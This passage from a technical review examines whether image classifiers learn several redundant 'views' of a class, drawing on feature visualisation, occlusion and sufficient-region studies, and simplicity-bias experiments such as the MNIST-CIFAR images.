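Another circuit in InceptionV1 does respond to either of two triggers for the same kind of object. Over several layers, one group of units detects left-facing dog heads and a mirrored group detects right-facing ones. The two groups inhibit each other, and later units respond to both orientations. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". They were somewhat surprised that gradient descent found it, because the network could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement.

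Either orientation may well be enough to identify a dog, but a photograph of one dog shows its head facing only one way. A network that had learned only left-facing heads would therefore still misclassify many right-facing dogs, and training on those images would keep pushing it to learn the other orientation. It should learn both even if the multi-view hypothesis is correct.

The inhibition between the groups also makes the circuit behave partly like an exclusive "or", whereas one would expect a car detector to do the opposite with two parts that usually appear together. Neither orientation replaces the other. Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. A dog's snout and ears, which appear in the same photograph, would be a closer analogue of wheels and headlights, but the left-right circuit doesn't show whether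 either would be enough on its own to recognise a dog.

### Separating a unit's triggers

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed a way to make a separate picture for each kind of image that activates a unit. They worked with a variant of AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, also trained on ImageNet. For an output unit such as "bell pepper", the method has four steps:

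1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of that class through the network and record the activity of a late hidden layer.
2. Reduce each record from 4,096 numbers to two, keeping similar images close together, and divide the resulting map into ten clusters.
3. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster.
4. Start the optimisation from each of these averages instead of from noise.

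For bell peppers, this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green ones. For "movie theater", it produced the building's exterior by day and by night, and the rows of seats inside. For "convertible", it produced cars of different colours seen from the front and from behind. In the first two layers, the triggers for a single unit did not differ noticeably. From the third layer on, the differences grew from small changes of pose and colour to entirely different objects. One unit in a late hidden layer seemed to combine a turtle with a scuba diver, and the photographs that activated it most also included whales and sharks.

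Most of these triggers are alternatives, like the two orientations of a dog's head. For example, a photograph of a cinema's exterior doesn't show its seats. The clusters also consist of whole photographs, each containing many parts of a scene, so they don't show which parts are needed to activate the unit.

The convertibles are more relevant, because a network that had learned only wheels should fail on a car seen from the front. A picture of a convertible from the front suggests that the network has learned something about that side of a car. But the optimisation started from an average of training photographs in the same cluster, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it might partly recover those photographs from their faint traces in the average. However, the finished pictures often differed from the starting images in details such as the number or size of the objects.

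The starting image doesn't always determine the result. When the optimisation for "bell pepper" started from a stuffed pepper, it produced a whole one, perhaps because stuffing doesn't affect the unit's activation. For one hidden unit, starting from a photocopier and from a truck produced the same yellow dog. The researchers also choose the number of clusters, so ten pictures of a class don't mean that the network has learned ten ways to recognise it.

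In the same experiments, two pictures optimised for "grocery store" showed what looked like rows of fruit. The network's top classes for them were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second each time. A pattern that excites a class's output unit may therefore not be sufficient to identify the class, because it may excite another class's unit more.

Allen-Zhu and Li also support their hypothesis with pictures of the channels in layer 23 of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, which they argue capture different views. The pictures suggest that different channels respond to different patterns, but they don't show whether any of these patterns identifies a class by itself. If the pictures did show several views of one class, they would also count against the single-network claim, since all the channels belong to the same network.

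### Can the pictures be trusted?

The argument so far relies on the assumption that a unit also responds in photographs to the pattern shown in its feature visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), first by building networks whose visualisations are deliberately misleading.

Geirhos and colleagues took InceptionV1's output units for feathers and doughnuts and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from images made by optimisation. The two are easy to tell apart because optimised images start as noise and never look quite natural. The classifier's output suppresses the doughnut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal when it is an optimised image. A new unit that receives both signals therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. They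 did this throughout the output layer, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they instead added units that are inactive for natural images, which made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

A second experiment used an unmodified InceptionV1. If a picture of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units along the way as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues measured the correlation between the two patterns of activity in each layer and placed it on a scale,

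$$s = \frac{r_{\text{picture}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}},$$

where $r_{\text{picture}}$ compares pictures with photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares photographs within a class and $r_{\text{different}}$ compares photographs from different classes. A good picture should score close to 1. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the scores were close to 0. In those layers, a picture of a cat had about as little in common with photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes did. The similarity increased only in the last third.

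They also proved that knowing a unit's maximum helps little in predicting its response to other inputs. If the activation always lies between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$, guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than $(f_{\max} - f_{\min})/2$. Someone who also knows which inputs produce the maximum and the minimum can't guarantee a smaller error, even if they know the function is a neural network. For example, units A and B have the same maximum and minimum but respond differently to windows alone.

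The misleading circuits require someone to alter the network on purpose, which Geirhos and colleagues accept may rarely happen. The theorem is about what can be guaranteed for every possible function, and units in ordinary trained networks may be more predictable. The comparison of activity is harder to dismiss because nobody had tampered with that network. It covers only pictures of output units, so it doesn't directly discredit a picture of a hidden unit such as the car detector. But similarity was low in some of the layers usually thought to detect parts of objects, which matter most here, so a picture for "car" that appears to contain wheels may not activate the units that respond to wheels in photographs.

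Geirhos and colleagues recommend using pictures to explore a network, then confirming the findings with other methods. Olah and colleagues had already followed part of this advice in their earlier work on circuits. They compared pictures with photographs from the dataset, which can reveal a second kind of trigger, and checked their interpretations of some units against the weights. For simple curve detectors, they also used artificial images to test how the response changed when they rotated a curve. An equivalent test for the car detector would vary the windows and wheels separately.

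### Ten thousand features from one network

More recent studies often look for features in combinations of units, because superposition makes single units misleading. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) extracts 10,000 features from the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about five for each unit in that layer. It approximates the layer's activity for every image as a weighted sum of these features.

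They then measured how much computation the network needs to detect each one. For a feature $z$ and a network with $n$ layers, the complexity is

$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell(z),$$

where $I_\ell(z)$ measures how well a linear function of layer $\ell$'s activity predicts the feature. A feature that is easy to predict from the early layers has a score near 0, and one that is barely available until the end has a score near 1. Grass, sky and lines were simple by this measure, while ears, whiskers and insect legs were complex.

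Complex features tended to appear later in training. By the end of training they also contributed less to the class scores than simple ones, although this was not yet true after the first pass through the data. This preference for simple features is known as simplicity bias. It is a problem for the seed claim, because networks with different seeds may all rely on the simplest view of a class. Fel and colleagues studied only one network, so they could not check this. Many of their simple features, such as sky, also don't identify a class by themselves.

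Removing the complex features progressively, starting with the most complex, noticeably reduced accuracy, even though most contributed little individually. A partly learned second view might have this effect, because it would contribute little to classifying most images but would decide the class of a few in which the main view is hidden. But many small cues that are never sufficient by themselves would produce the same result.

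Fel and colleagues also found that complex features were less redundant than simple ones, because less information about them remained after hiding 10%, 50% or 90% of the layer's units. Like Allen-Zhu and Li's removal of ResNet channels, this test measures redundancy between units, not between parts of an object.

The number of features here doesn't show how many views there are, because Fel and colleagues chose to extract ten per class, just as Nguyen and colleagues chose ten clusters. Researchers could test the claim about seeds by matching features between networks, as Kang and Kim did in 2026 with students and teachers. They would also need to extract features from the same network several times to show how much of the difference between networks comes from the method, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders are unstable.

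### Which claims pictures can support

Pictures of units are most relevant to the single-network claim, and they mostly count against it. InceptionV1 has detectors for windows and for wheels, and its car detector uses both, so training did not make the network ignore either part. The claim would still hold if the network had missed headlights. But failing to find a headlight unit wouldn't prove that the network had missed them, because superposition could have spread the information across units whose pictures show something else.

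Testing whether the cues a network learns depend on its random seed requires feature visualisations from several networks that differ only in their seeds, like the ten whose heatmaps Allen-Zhu and Li compared. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet, and suspect that similar features form in most image classifiers, though they call their evidence anecdotal. If they are right, chance has little influence on early features such as curve detectors. Olah and colleagues did not make the same comparison for wheel or window detectors, which the multi-view hypothesis predicts will differ between networks.

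For the data claim, pictures can suggest which parts of an object to test, but they can't show that one part is enough. Optimisation adds every part that raises the unit's activation, including parts that aren't necessary. Even when the unit is strongly activated, the network may predict another class whose unit is more active. The direct test is to cover the wheels in a photograph of a car and see whether the network still classifies it correctly.

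## Occlusion studies: how many parts of an image suffice

In an occlusion study, researchers hide part of an image, such as the wheels of a car, and measure how the network's output changes. Such studies have found that networks can often classify a photograph from any of several separate parts. How often they can do this depends heavily on the network and on what counts as recognising the image. In one comparison, the share of photographs with at least two such parts ranged from 5% to 98%.

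### Covering one part at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an eight-layer ImageNet classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability the network gave the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and the top class became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the output was most sensitive to the wheel, but the most active channel in the last convolutional layer responded to text on the car. Visualising that channel would therefore have highlighted a part that mattered less to the output.

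The Pomeranian's face is a necessary region because hiding it changes the classification. Sliding a square across the image can find necessary regions, but it misses redundant ones. If wheels and headlights are each enough to identify a car, covering either one has little effect, just like covering a patch of sky.

To tell the two apart, researchers also need the reverse test, in which they hide everything except one part. A sufficient region is a part that still gets the original classification when it is shown alone, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does. For a photograph of a car with visible wheels and headlights, the two tests together distinguish four kinds of network:

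| What the network needs | Wheels hidden | Only wheels visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels | fails | succeeds |
| Headlights | succeeds | fails |
| Both | fails | fails |
| Either | succeeds | succeeds |

### Enough alone, but not necessary

The last row of the table indicates redundancy. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a research group's account of its own work, reports that the group came across this pattern in a photograph of a school bus. A small patch of the image was enough for the network to classify it confidently, but the network remained confident when the researchers removed that patch.

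If the network still recognises the bus without the patch, the rest of the image is a sufficient region, so it must contain a minimal sufficient region that shares no pixels with the patch. Finding this pattern is therefore the same as finding two sufficient regions that do not overlap.

A classifier is monotonic if revealing more of an image never undoes a correct classification. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) proves that for such a classifier, every sufficient region overlaps every necessary one. If two such regions did not overlap, hiding the necessary one would leave the sufficient one visible, and the network would still classify the image correctly. Changing the classification therefore requires hiding part of every sufficient region.

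*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows that having several sufficient regions in an image can raise a common measure called the deletion score. A program removes the image's pixels in order of importance, and the score is the network's average confidence along the way, as a share of its original confidence. Researchers usually take a low score as a sign that the program has found the right pixels. A photograph of a bison scored 0.10 and one of a starfish scored 0.32, although the ranking of the starfish's pixels was no worse. The starfish photograph contained four separate sufficient regions, and the network stayed confident until the program had damaged them all.

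Revealing more of an image can lower a real network's confidence in the class. When Chockler and colleagues revealed the pixels of ImageNet photographs in order of importance, a ResNet-50's average confidence over the partly revealed images was 11% higher than for the complete photographs. Some of the pixels revealed last must therefore have reduced its confidence.

The number of sufficient regions can also differ from the number of views. A starfish has several similar arms, so its four regions may be four examples of the same cue. In another photograph, where a person partly hides a bus, a ResNet-50 could recognise the bus from the rear tyre alone, or from the front tyre and a small piece of the rear one. A network that had learned only wheels could produce this result. Allen-Zhu and Li's model allows this, because one view can appear in several patches, each of which might be enough. Several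 sufficient regions are therefore evidence against the single-network claim only if they show different kinds of parts.

A count of sufficient regions can also be too low, because it includes only cues that the tested network has learned. A photograph with one sufficient region might also show headlights that the network never learned to detect.

### Counting regions on a grid of 49 patches

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, made the first large count of sufficient regions. They divided each of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and tested which combinations of patches were enough for VGG, an older convolutional network. A set of patches $N$ from an image $x$ counted as sufficient if

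$$f_c(N) \geq 0.9\, f_c(x),$$

where $f_c$ is the probability that the network gives its original class $c$. If the network gave the complete photograph an 80% probability of showing a goldfinch, for example, the visible patches had to reach 72%. The set was minimal if none of its subsets passed the test.

There are $2^{49}$ combinations of patches, or about 560 trillion, so Shitole and colleagues could not test them all. They used a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of promising combinations and extends them step by step:

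1. Start with the 15 patches that a heatmap ranks as most important.
2. Extend each of these by one patch in 15 different ways, again choosing patches that the heatmap ranks highly.
3. Keep the 15 combinations to which the network gives the highest probability.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the combinations pass the 90% threshold.

They also ran a narrower beam search that kept three combinations, and an exhaustive search of only the ten highest-ranked patches in the heatmap.

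About 80% of the photographs had a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, which is about a fifth of the image. In the other 20%, the network needed between 11 and all 49 patches. A small sufficient region does not establish redundancy, however, since it could be the only one. Shitole and colleagues therefore also counted how many non-overlapping regions each photograph had, but their two tables of results appear to be inconsistent. This table combines them:

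| Search | Mean number of regions | Most common number | Images with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive, ten patches | 1.56 | 1 | 87% |
| Beam of 3 | 1.72 | 1 | 84% |
| Beam of 15 | 1.87 | 2 | 79% |

If 79% of the photographs have exactly one region, the most common number cannot be two. A mean of 1.87 doesn't fit either. Another 15% of the photographs have two regions, 2% have three and 1% have four. The remaining 3% would need to average about 23 regions to produce that mean, but the search keeps at most 15.

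In the version with a mean of 1.87 regions and a mode of two, VGG could usually recognise an object from either of two separate parts. If those parts were of different kinds, that would support the data claim and count against the single-network claim. In the version where 79% of photographs have a single region, VGG usually has only one part to rely on. That could be because most photographs show only one view, or because they show several and VGG has learned only one of them. Testing a single network cannot distinguish these explanations.

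Later evidence favours the lower count. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) ran the same program on VGG19 with 3,923 ImageNet photographs. They found exactly one region in 83% of them, and their counts give a mean of 1.25 regions per photograph. The research group's own summary is also consistent with the lower count. In it, the group reports that about 30% of images have more than one region if two regions may share a patch, close to the 31% with two to five regions in Shitole and colleagues' second table.

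By this definition, VGG can recognise only about a fifth of photographs in two separate ways. The coarse grid may hide some redundancy, because a car's window and wheel can fall into the same patch, which would make the two regions overlap. When Shitole and colleagues allowed regions to share one patch, the proportion of photographs with only one region fell from 79% to 59%.

### What counts as enough

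The 90% threshold is controversial. Suppose a network gives a complete photograph a 30% probability of showing a car. A region then needs only 27% for "car" to count as sufficient, even if the network gives "truck" a higher probability for that region. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) reject the threshold for this reason. They accept a region only if its top class matches that of the complete image.

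In practice, this problem is small at the threshold Shitole and colleagues used. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening checked the regions the program found for a ResNet-50. At the 90% threshold, 94% of the regions had the right top class, but at a 1% threshold only 2% did. In one case, the class the region was supposed to explain ranked 831st out of 1,000.

Requiring only that the top class be correct has the opposite weakness, because it accepts a region however low the network's confidence is. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening wrote a search program, MultEx, that isn't tied to a grid, and ran it with and without a confidence requirement. The table gives the share of ImageNet photographs in which MultEx found at least two non-overlapping regions. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with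 design ideas borrowed from transformers.

| Network | Right top class and 90% of original confidence | Right top class only |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 48% | 92% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 13% | 98% |
| ViT-B/32 | 5% | 31% |

The ConvNeXt seems to have almost no redundancy by the stricter standard and almost complete redundancy by the looser one. Chockler and colleagues conclude that it needs few pixels to classify an image but many to do so with high confidence. The looser standard also makes each region smaller, so a part that counts as one region in the first column might count as two in the second.

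Both standards are relevant to the multi-view hypothesis. In Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, a network recognises a car if "car" has the highest score, which is the looser standard. But wheels already make the network confident, which stops it from learning headlights. For a network that had learned one view fully and another partly, one region of the image would give high confidence and a second would only just produce the right class. The ConvNeXt's results would fit such a network, but they would also fit one that adds up many small cues.

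### Predicting what a network will do

Shitole and colleagues also tested whether people understand a network better when they see several sufficient regions. They presented the regions as a structured attention graph. The top level shows up to three different minimal regions, each with the network's confidence. Each level below shows versions of these regions with one more patch removed, until the confidence falls below 40%.

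Sixty engineering students, divided into three groups, each answered ten questions. For each question they saw a photograph and two copies with different parts hidden, and chose the copy they thought the network would more confidently assign to the original class. One group received the graphs, and the other two received heatmaps made by the methods Grad-CAM and I-GOS. The students with graphs answered 8.6 questions correctly on average, while those with heatmaps answered 5.3 and 5.4, hardly better than guessing.

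Another 40 students used reduced versions of the graphs. They scored significantly lower than students with the full graphs if they could not click on an answer to highlight the relevant parts of the graph, or if they saw only the minimal regions without the versions below them. Even without the clicking, students scored significantly higher with the graphs than with heatmaps.

According to the group's later summary, the study focused on images with several sufficient regions, so it doesn't show how common such images are. It does suggest that a single heatmap gives people a poor idea of how the network will respond to these images when part of the object is hidden. The students took about 70% longer to answer with the graphs than with heatmaps.

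### Networks that combine parts and networks that accept alternatives

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used the same kind of search to compare architectures. They distinguish two ways a network can cope when part of an image is hidden. A disjunctive network can switch to another combination of parts that is also enough to recognise the class. A compositional network adds up evidence from many parts, so losing one lowers its confidence only a little.

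To measure the second property, they removed patches one at a time from each minimal sufficient region and counted how many of the smaller sets kept at least half of the original confidence. For a region of seven patches that just reaches 90%, the count is zero if the network needs all seven, and 63 if each patch contributes equally, because any four patches are then enough.

They ran the test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, again with a 7 × 7 grid and a 90% threshold, but with hidden patches blurred instead of black. These are the averages per photograph for some of the networks:

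| Network | Minimal sufficient regions | Patches per region | Smaller sets with half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |
| LeViT-256 (transformer), distilled | 12.6 | 5.5 | 254 |

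Ordinary convolutional networks are mostly disjunctive and ordinary transformers mostly compositional, while ConvNeXt has both properties. The number of regions is much higher than in Shitole and colleagues' count because these regions can overlap. Without overlap, LeViT's 12.6 regions of 5.5 patches would need 69 patches, but the grid has only 49. A few photographs with very large regions can dominate the averages in the last column, because the number of possible subsets doubles with every additional patch.

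Jiang and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one design element at a time. Normalisation, the step that keeps a network's activity within a steady range, had the largest effect. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately, whereas layer normalisation rescales all the channels together. When they replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, the number of smaller sets fell from 3,090 to 673 in a version of ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in a version of Swin. Their measurements suggest that this happens because batch normalisation makes a few channels much more active than the rest, and these channels dominate the classification.

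The accuracy of both networks changed by only about half a percentage point, and the training images were the same. The number of parts that suffice therefore depends partly on the network, and the count from a single architecture cannot be taken as the number of views in the data.

Allen-Zhu and Li's theory predicts that distillation gives a network additional views. Jiang and colleagues trained DeiT-S with and without distillation, using three seeds for each version. The distilled networks had an average of 10.6 sufficient regions, compared with 7.7 for the others. However, the teacher was a convolutional network, so the students may have learned its general way of classifying images, in which small combinations of parts are enough, without learning to detect any parts that the other transformers had missed.

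The number of regions was also fairly stable across training runs with different seeds. For a ResNet-50 it was 9.1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Under the seed claim, networks with different seeds would have about the same number of sufficient regions, but in different places. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the places, so this result neither supports nor contradicts the claim.

### What to put in place of the hidden pixels

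Every occlusion study has to fill the hidden area with something, which produces an image unlike any in the training set. A black patch adds edges that the network may respond to. Blurring avoids this but leaves some of the original colours and coarse shapes visible. Shitole and colleagues mainly used black. When they used blurring instead, more photographs had a small sufficient region.

Jiang and colleagues' comparison depends heavily on what fills the hidden patches. When they used a uniform grey instead of a blurred image, the number of smaller sets fell from 5,360 to 769 for ConvNeXt-T and from 7,268 to 1,374 for Swin-T, but only from 297 to 234 for ResNet-50. The order of the networks stayed roughly the same, but most of the difference between them disappeared. The compositional networks may have been adding up some evidence from the blurred background. The number of minimal sufficient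 regions, however, changed by no more than about 13% for any of the four networks tested with both fills.

The pattern of the hidden area can matter more than its size. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Naseer and colleagues in which randomly removing half of the image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, while DeiT-S still reached 70%. The sufficient regions that Chockler and colleagues found for a ResNet-50 covered only about 3% of an ImageNet photograph on average. A search looks for the arrangement of visible pixels that works best for the network, while random removal leaves scattered fragments and many artificial edges.

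Occlusion tests are more convincing when the network succeeds than when it fails. If it recognises a car from a wheel on a blank background, the wheel was evidently enough for that network. If it fails, the wheel may not be enough, or the blank background may have disrupted the network's processing.

### Fifteen models and their smallest regions

Kelly and colleagues used ReX, the program that produced the starfish and bus examples, to compare 15 models from five families on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. ReX repeatedly divides an image into four parts, tests which combinations preserve the top class, and subdivides the parts that matter. It then reveals pixels in order of importance until the network returns its original class.

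The size of the resulting regions varied fivefold:

| Family | Average share of the image |
|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 5.0–8.1% |
| EVA (very large transformers) | 5.4–7.0% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 13.4–14.4% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% |

ConvNeXt-V2 Huge v1 and EVA Giant needed the smallest regions, at 5.0% and 5.4% of the image. Smaller regions leave more room for redundancy, since an image can hold 20 separate regions of 5% but only four of 25%. But the study measured one region per model and image, so it doesn't show whether other sufficient regions exist. Kelly and colleagues suggest that very small regions may be a sign of overfitting. They also point out that the hidden pixels had a constant value, so almost all the test images were unlike the training data. Some of the difference in region size may reflect how well each model handles such images.

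Sometimes the models' regions were in different places. For one photograph of a seashell, most of the regions were near the top of the shell, but ResNet-152's was somewhere else entirely. To measure the overlap of two regions $A$ and $B$, Kelly and colleagues used the Dice coefficient,

$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions with no pixels in common. Between the best models of the five families, the average was never higher than 0.30.

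Region size partly explains this. A region that covers 5.4% of the image cannot have a coefficient above 0.38 with one that covers 23%, even if the larger region completely contains the smaller. The comparison between EVA Giant and ConvNeXt is more informative because their regions are about the same size. Their coefficient was 0.29, compared with about 0.06 for regions placed at random. The two models evidently use some of the same pixels, but these make up less than a third of each region.

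These differences do not test the seed claim, because the models also differ in architecture, size and pretraining data. Nor do they show that one model has missed a cue that another uses. Each region is just the one that ReX ranks highest, so the top and the bottom of the shell could each be enough for both models, even if ReX ranks them differently for each model.

Jiang and colleagues tested how well one network recognises images from the regions another relies on, a procedure they call cross-testing. They revealed an image's pixels in the order given by one network's heatmap and measured a second network's average confidence relative to the complete image. With heatmaps from VGG19, the other networks scored between 0.80 and 0.88, but with heatmaps from the newer ConvNeXt-T, VGG19 scored only 0.65. Jiang and colleagues infer that older networks such as VGG19 use fewer features, probably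 a subset of those that the newer ones use. This supports the idea that a network can ignore useful cues in its training images, although the cause here is the architecture or the training method rather than chance alone.

### What the regions contain

A region can be sufficient for a network's classification without being a view, because a view has to identify the class. In a photograph of a tennis player, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening found three separate regions that a ResNet-50 classified as "racket". Two of them contained part of the racket. The third showed only the player's shorts, and the network classified it with slightly higher confidence, at 25% compared with about 23%. People wear shorts without carrying a racket, so it would be wrong to count all three regions as ways to recognise one.

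The research group behind the school bus example found a more serious case in a network trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. For some patients, a character printed in the corner of the image was enough for a positive result, even with the chest blurred. After the group removed such characters from the data, the network performed much better on new images. The printed character was a spurious cue, which is a cue that predicts the class in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

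Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found sufficient regions that contain no recognisable parts. They searched for individual pixels instead of patches. Their method starts with the complete image and repeatedly hides the pixel whose loss reduces the network's confidence least. On CIFAR-10, the networks could reach 99% confidence with fewer than 5% of the pixels, or about 50 scattered dots in a 32 × 32 image. People could not make out what these images showed. The networks classified images reduced to 5% of their pixels as accurately as the complete images, and with slightly more confidence.

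Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in patterns that mean nothing to people. They argue that the patterns are real regularities in the data, because new networks trained only on the selected pixels reached almost the same test accuracy as networks trained on complete images. They obtained a similar result for ImageNet with 10% of the pixels, many of them at the edges of the photographs, where the main object is less likely to be.

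The retraining result may overstate how much information the pixels themselves contain. The first network chose these pixels to support its own prediction, so their positions can also reveal that prediction. If it tends to keep pixels along a wing for "aeroplane" and around the face for "cat", a new network could learn to classify the images partly from the pixels' positions. Random selections of 5% of the pixels, whose positions reveal nothing about the prediction, were much less useful.

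Overinterpretation complicates the evidence for the data claim. It shows that images contain far more redundancy than the car example suggests, since a network can recognise the class from a few dozen pixels without the rest of the object. But if such pixel patterns are common, many of the sufficient regions in the other studies may also work because of details that nobody would call a part of the object. Coarse patches reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. A count of sufficient regions is stronger evidence for several views if researchers have checked that the regions show different parts, and that these parts also identify the class in other images.

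Occlusion also cannot separate cues that occupy the same pixels, such as a car's outline, paintwork and colour. Researchers can instead suppress one kind of information throughout the image. Converting a photograph to greyscale, for example, removes its colour but leaves the outlines. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) applies controlled suppression to shape, texture and colour, and disputes the widely cited conclusion that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture. Like occlusion, suppression can reveal redundancy. If a network still recognises a class without texture and also without shape, but fails when both are missing, either one is enough.

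### Do networks with different seeds accept the same regions?

Carter and colleagues also come closest in this literature to testing the seed claim. They used one ResNet-18 to select 5% of the pixels in each CIFAR-10 test image, then tested other networks on those pixels. The original network classified 94.8% of these reduced images correctly. A second ResNet-18, trained separately in the same way, classified only 25.8% correctly. A ResNet-20 and a VGG16 scored 29.2% and 27.5%, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

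A change of seed therefore mattered as much as a change of architecture. Carter and colleagues conclude that a network could rely on many different statistical patterns, and that the training images do not determine which ones it learns. This is close to the seed claim, except that the patterns are sets of pixels instead of views.

The accuracy of 25.8% is lower than the simplest version of the theory predicts. In that version, two networks should share a view in half of the classes, so the second would recognise about half of the first one's regions and guess the rest, for an accuracy of about 55%. The observed accuracy would mean that they share a view in fewer than one class in five. There might be more than two views per class. But the search may also have selected pixels that suit one particular network's response to an almost blank image, and then the failure of other networks would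 be weak evidence about what they detect in ordinary photographs.

Jiang and colleagues' cross-tests support the second explanation. They used larger regions with a blurred background, and even networks with different architectures responded well to many of each other's regions. Networks may therefore agree about which parts of an object matter and differ mainly in the fine details. A better test of the seed claim would be to find coarse sufficient regions for one network, check that they show recognisable parts, and present them to networks that differ only in their seeds. If some of those networks consistently failed on wheels and others on headlights, the seed would have determined which view each network learned.

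## An easy cue beside a hard one: the MNIST-CIFAR images

The views in ordinary photographs are hard to count because nobody knows in advance how many a class has. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by building images with two known cues. Each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and either half is enough, or nearly enough, to identify the class. All the networks they trained on these images used the digit and ignored the photograph.

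### Shuffling one half at a time

Each image combines a handwritten digit from MNIST with a photograph from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digits are easy to tell apart, and a GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) trained on the photographs alone classified 95.4% of them correctly. Either cue is therefore usually enough to identify the class, so the data claim holds almost by construction.

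To find out which half of the image a network used, Shah and colleagues replaced either the digit or the photograph in each test image with the one from another test image chosen at random. The replaced half then carried no information about the class. They measured the network's AUC, which is 1 if its scores separate the two classes perfectly and about 0.5 if they are unrelated to the class.

| Network | Original images | Photographs shuffled | Digits shuffled |
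|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

Shuffling the photographs also barely changed the scores, so the networks classified a zero with a truck about as confidently as a zero with a car. Two other combinations of digits and photographs gave the same result.

These figures make it unlikely that the network used the photograph even partly. A network that gave the photograph some weight would tend to rank trucks above cars among images with the same digit, which would raise the AUC well above 0.5. The AUC would stay near 0.5 only if that weight were so small that differences in handwriting outweighed it.

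### Larger networks, adversarial training and ensembles

Shah and colleagues study simplicity bias, the preference for easy cues, and define a cue's difficulty by the boundary a classifier needs to use it. In their synthetic data, each input is a list of numbers, many of which are enough on their own to identify the class. A single threshold on the easiest number separates the two classes. Along the other numbers, the classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs four or six thresholds.

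A network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on the one-threshold cue, even when the data also contained 249 harder cues. Changing the optimiser or activation function made no difference, and neither did dropout or weight decay.

Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead a network, made the networks for the joined images much harder to fool. Shah and colleagues report that these networks still ignored the photograph. The accompanying table shows the opposite, but it probably contains a labelling error.

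The networks relied on the easy cue even when it was less accurate than the others. In one experiment it was uninformative in 10% of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, while 49 seven-band cues were each perfectly accurate. The networks scored about 95% on new examples but between 98% and 99.9% on the 40,000 training examples, so they had memorised many of the examples that the easy cue could not classify. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory similarly predicts that a network that recognises cars by their wheels will memorise training images of cars without wheels. In this experiment, about 4,000 training examples with an uninformative easy cue were not enough to make a network learn a second cue.

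Shah and colleagues tested ensembles only on synthetic data. In one dataset, the easy cue was uninformative half the time. Every network relied on it and misclassified the same examples. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks scored 75%, the same as a single network.

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) uses images made by joining four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. All four predict the class. In five repetitions with 32 models each, every model trained by existing methods used only the handwritten digit.

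### Why every seed picks the digit

In these experiments the single-network claim holds in an extreme form, but the seed claim fails. This is consistent with Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, because random starting weights almost never give a much weaker view the initial advantage it needs.

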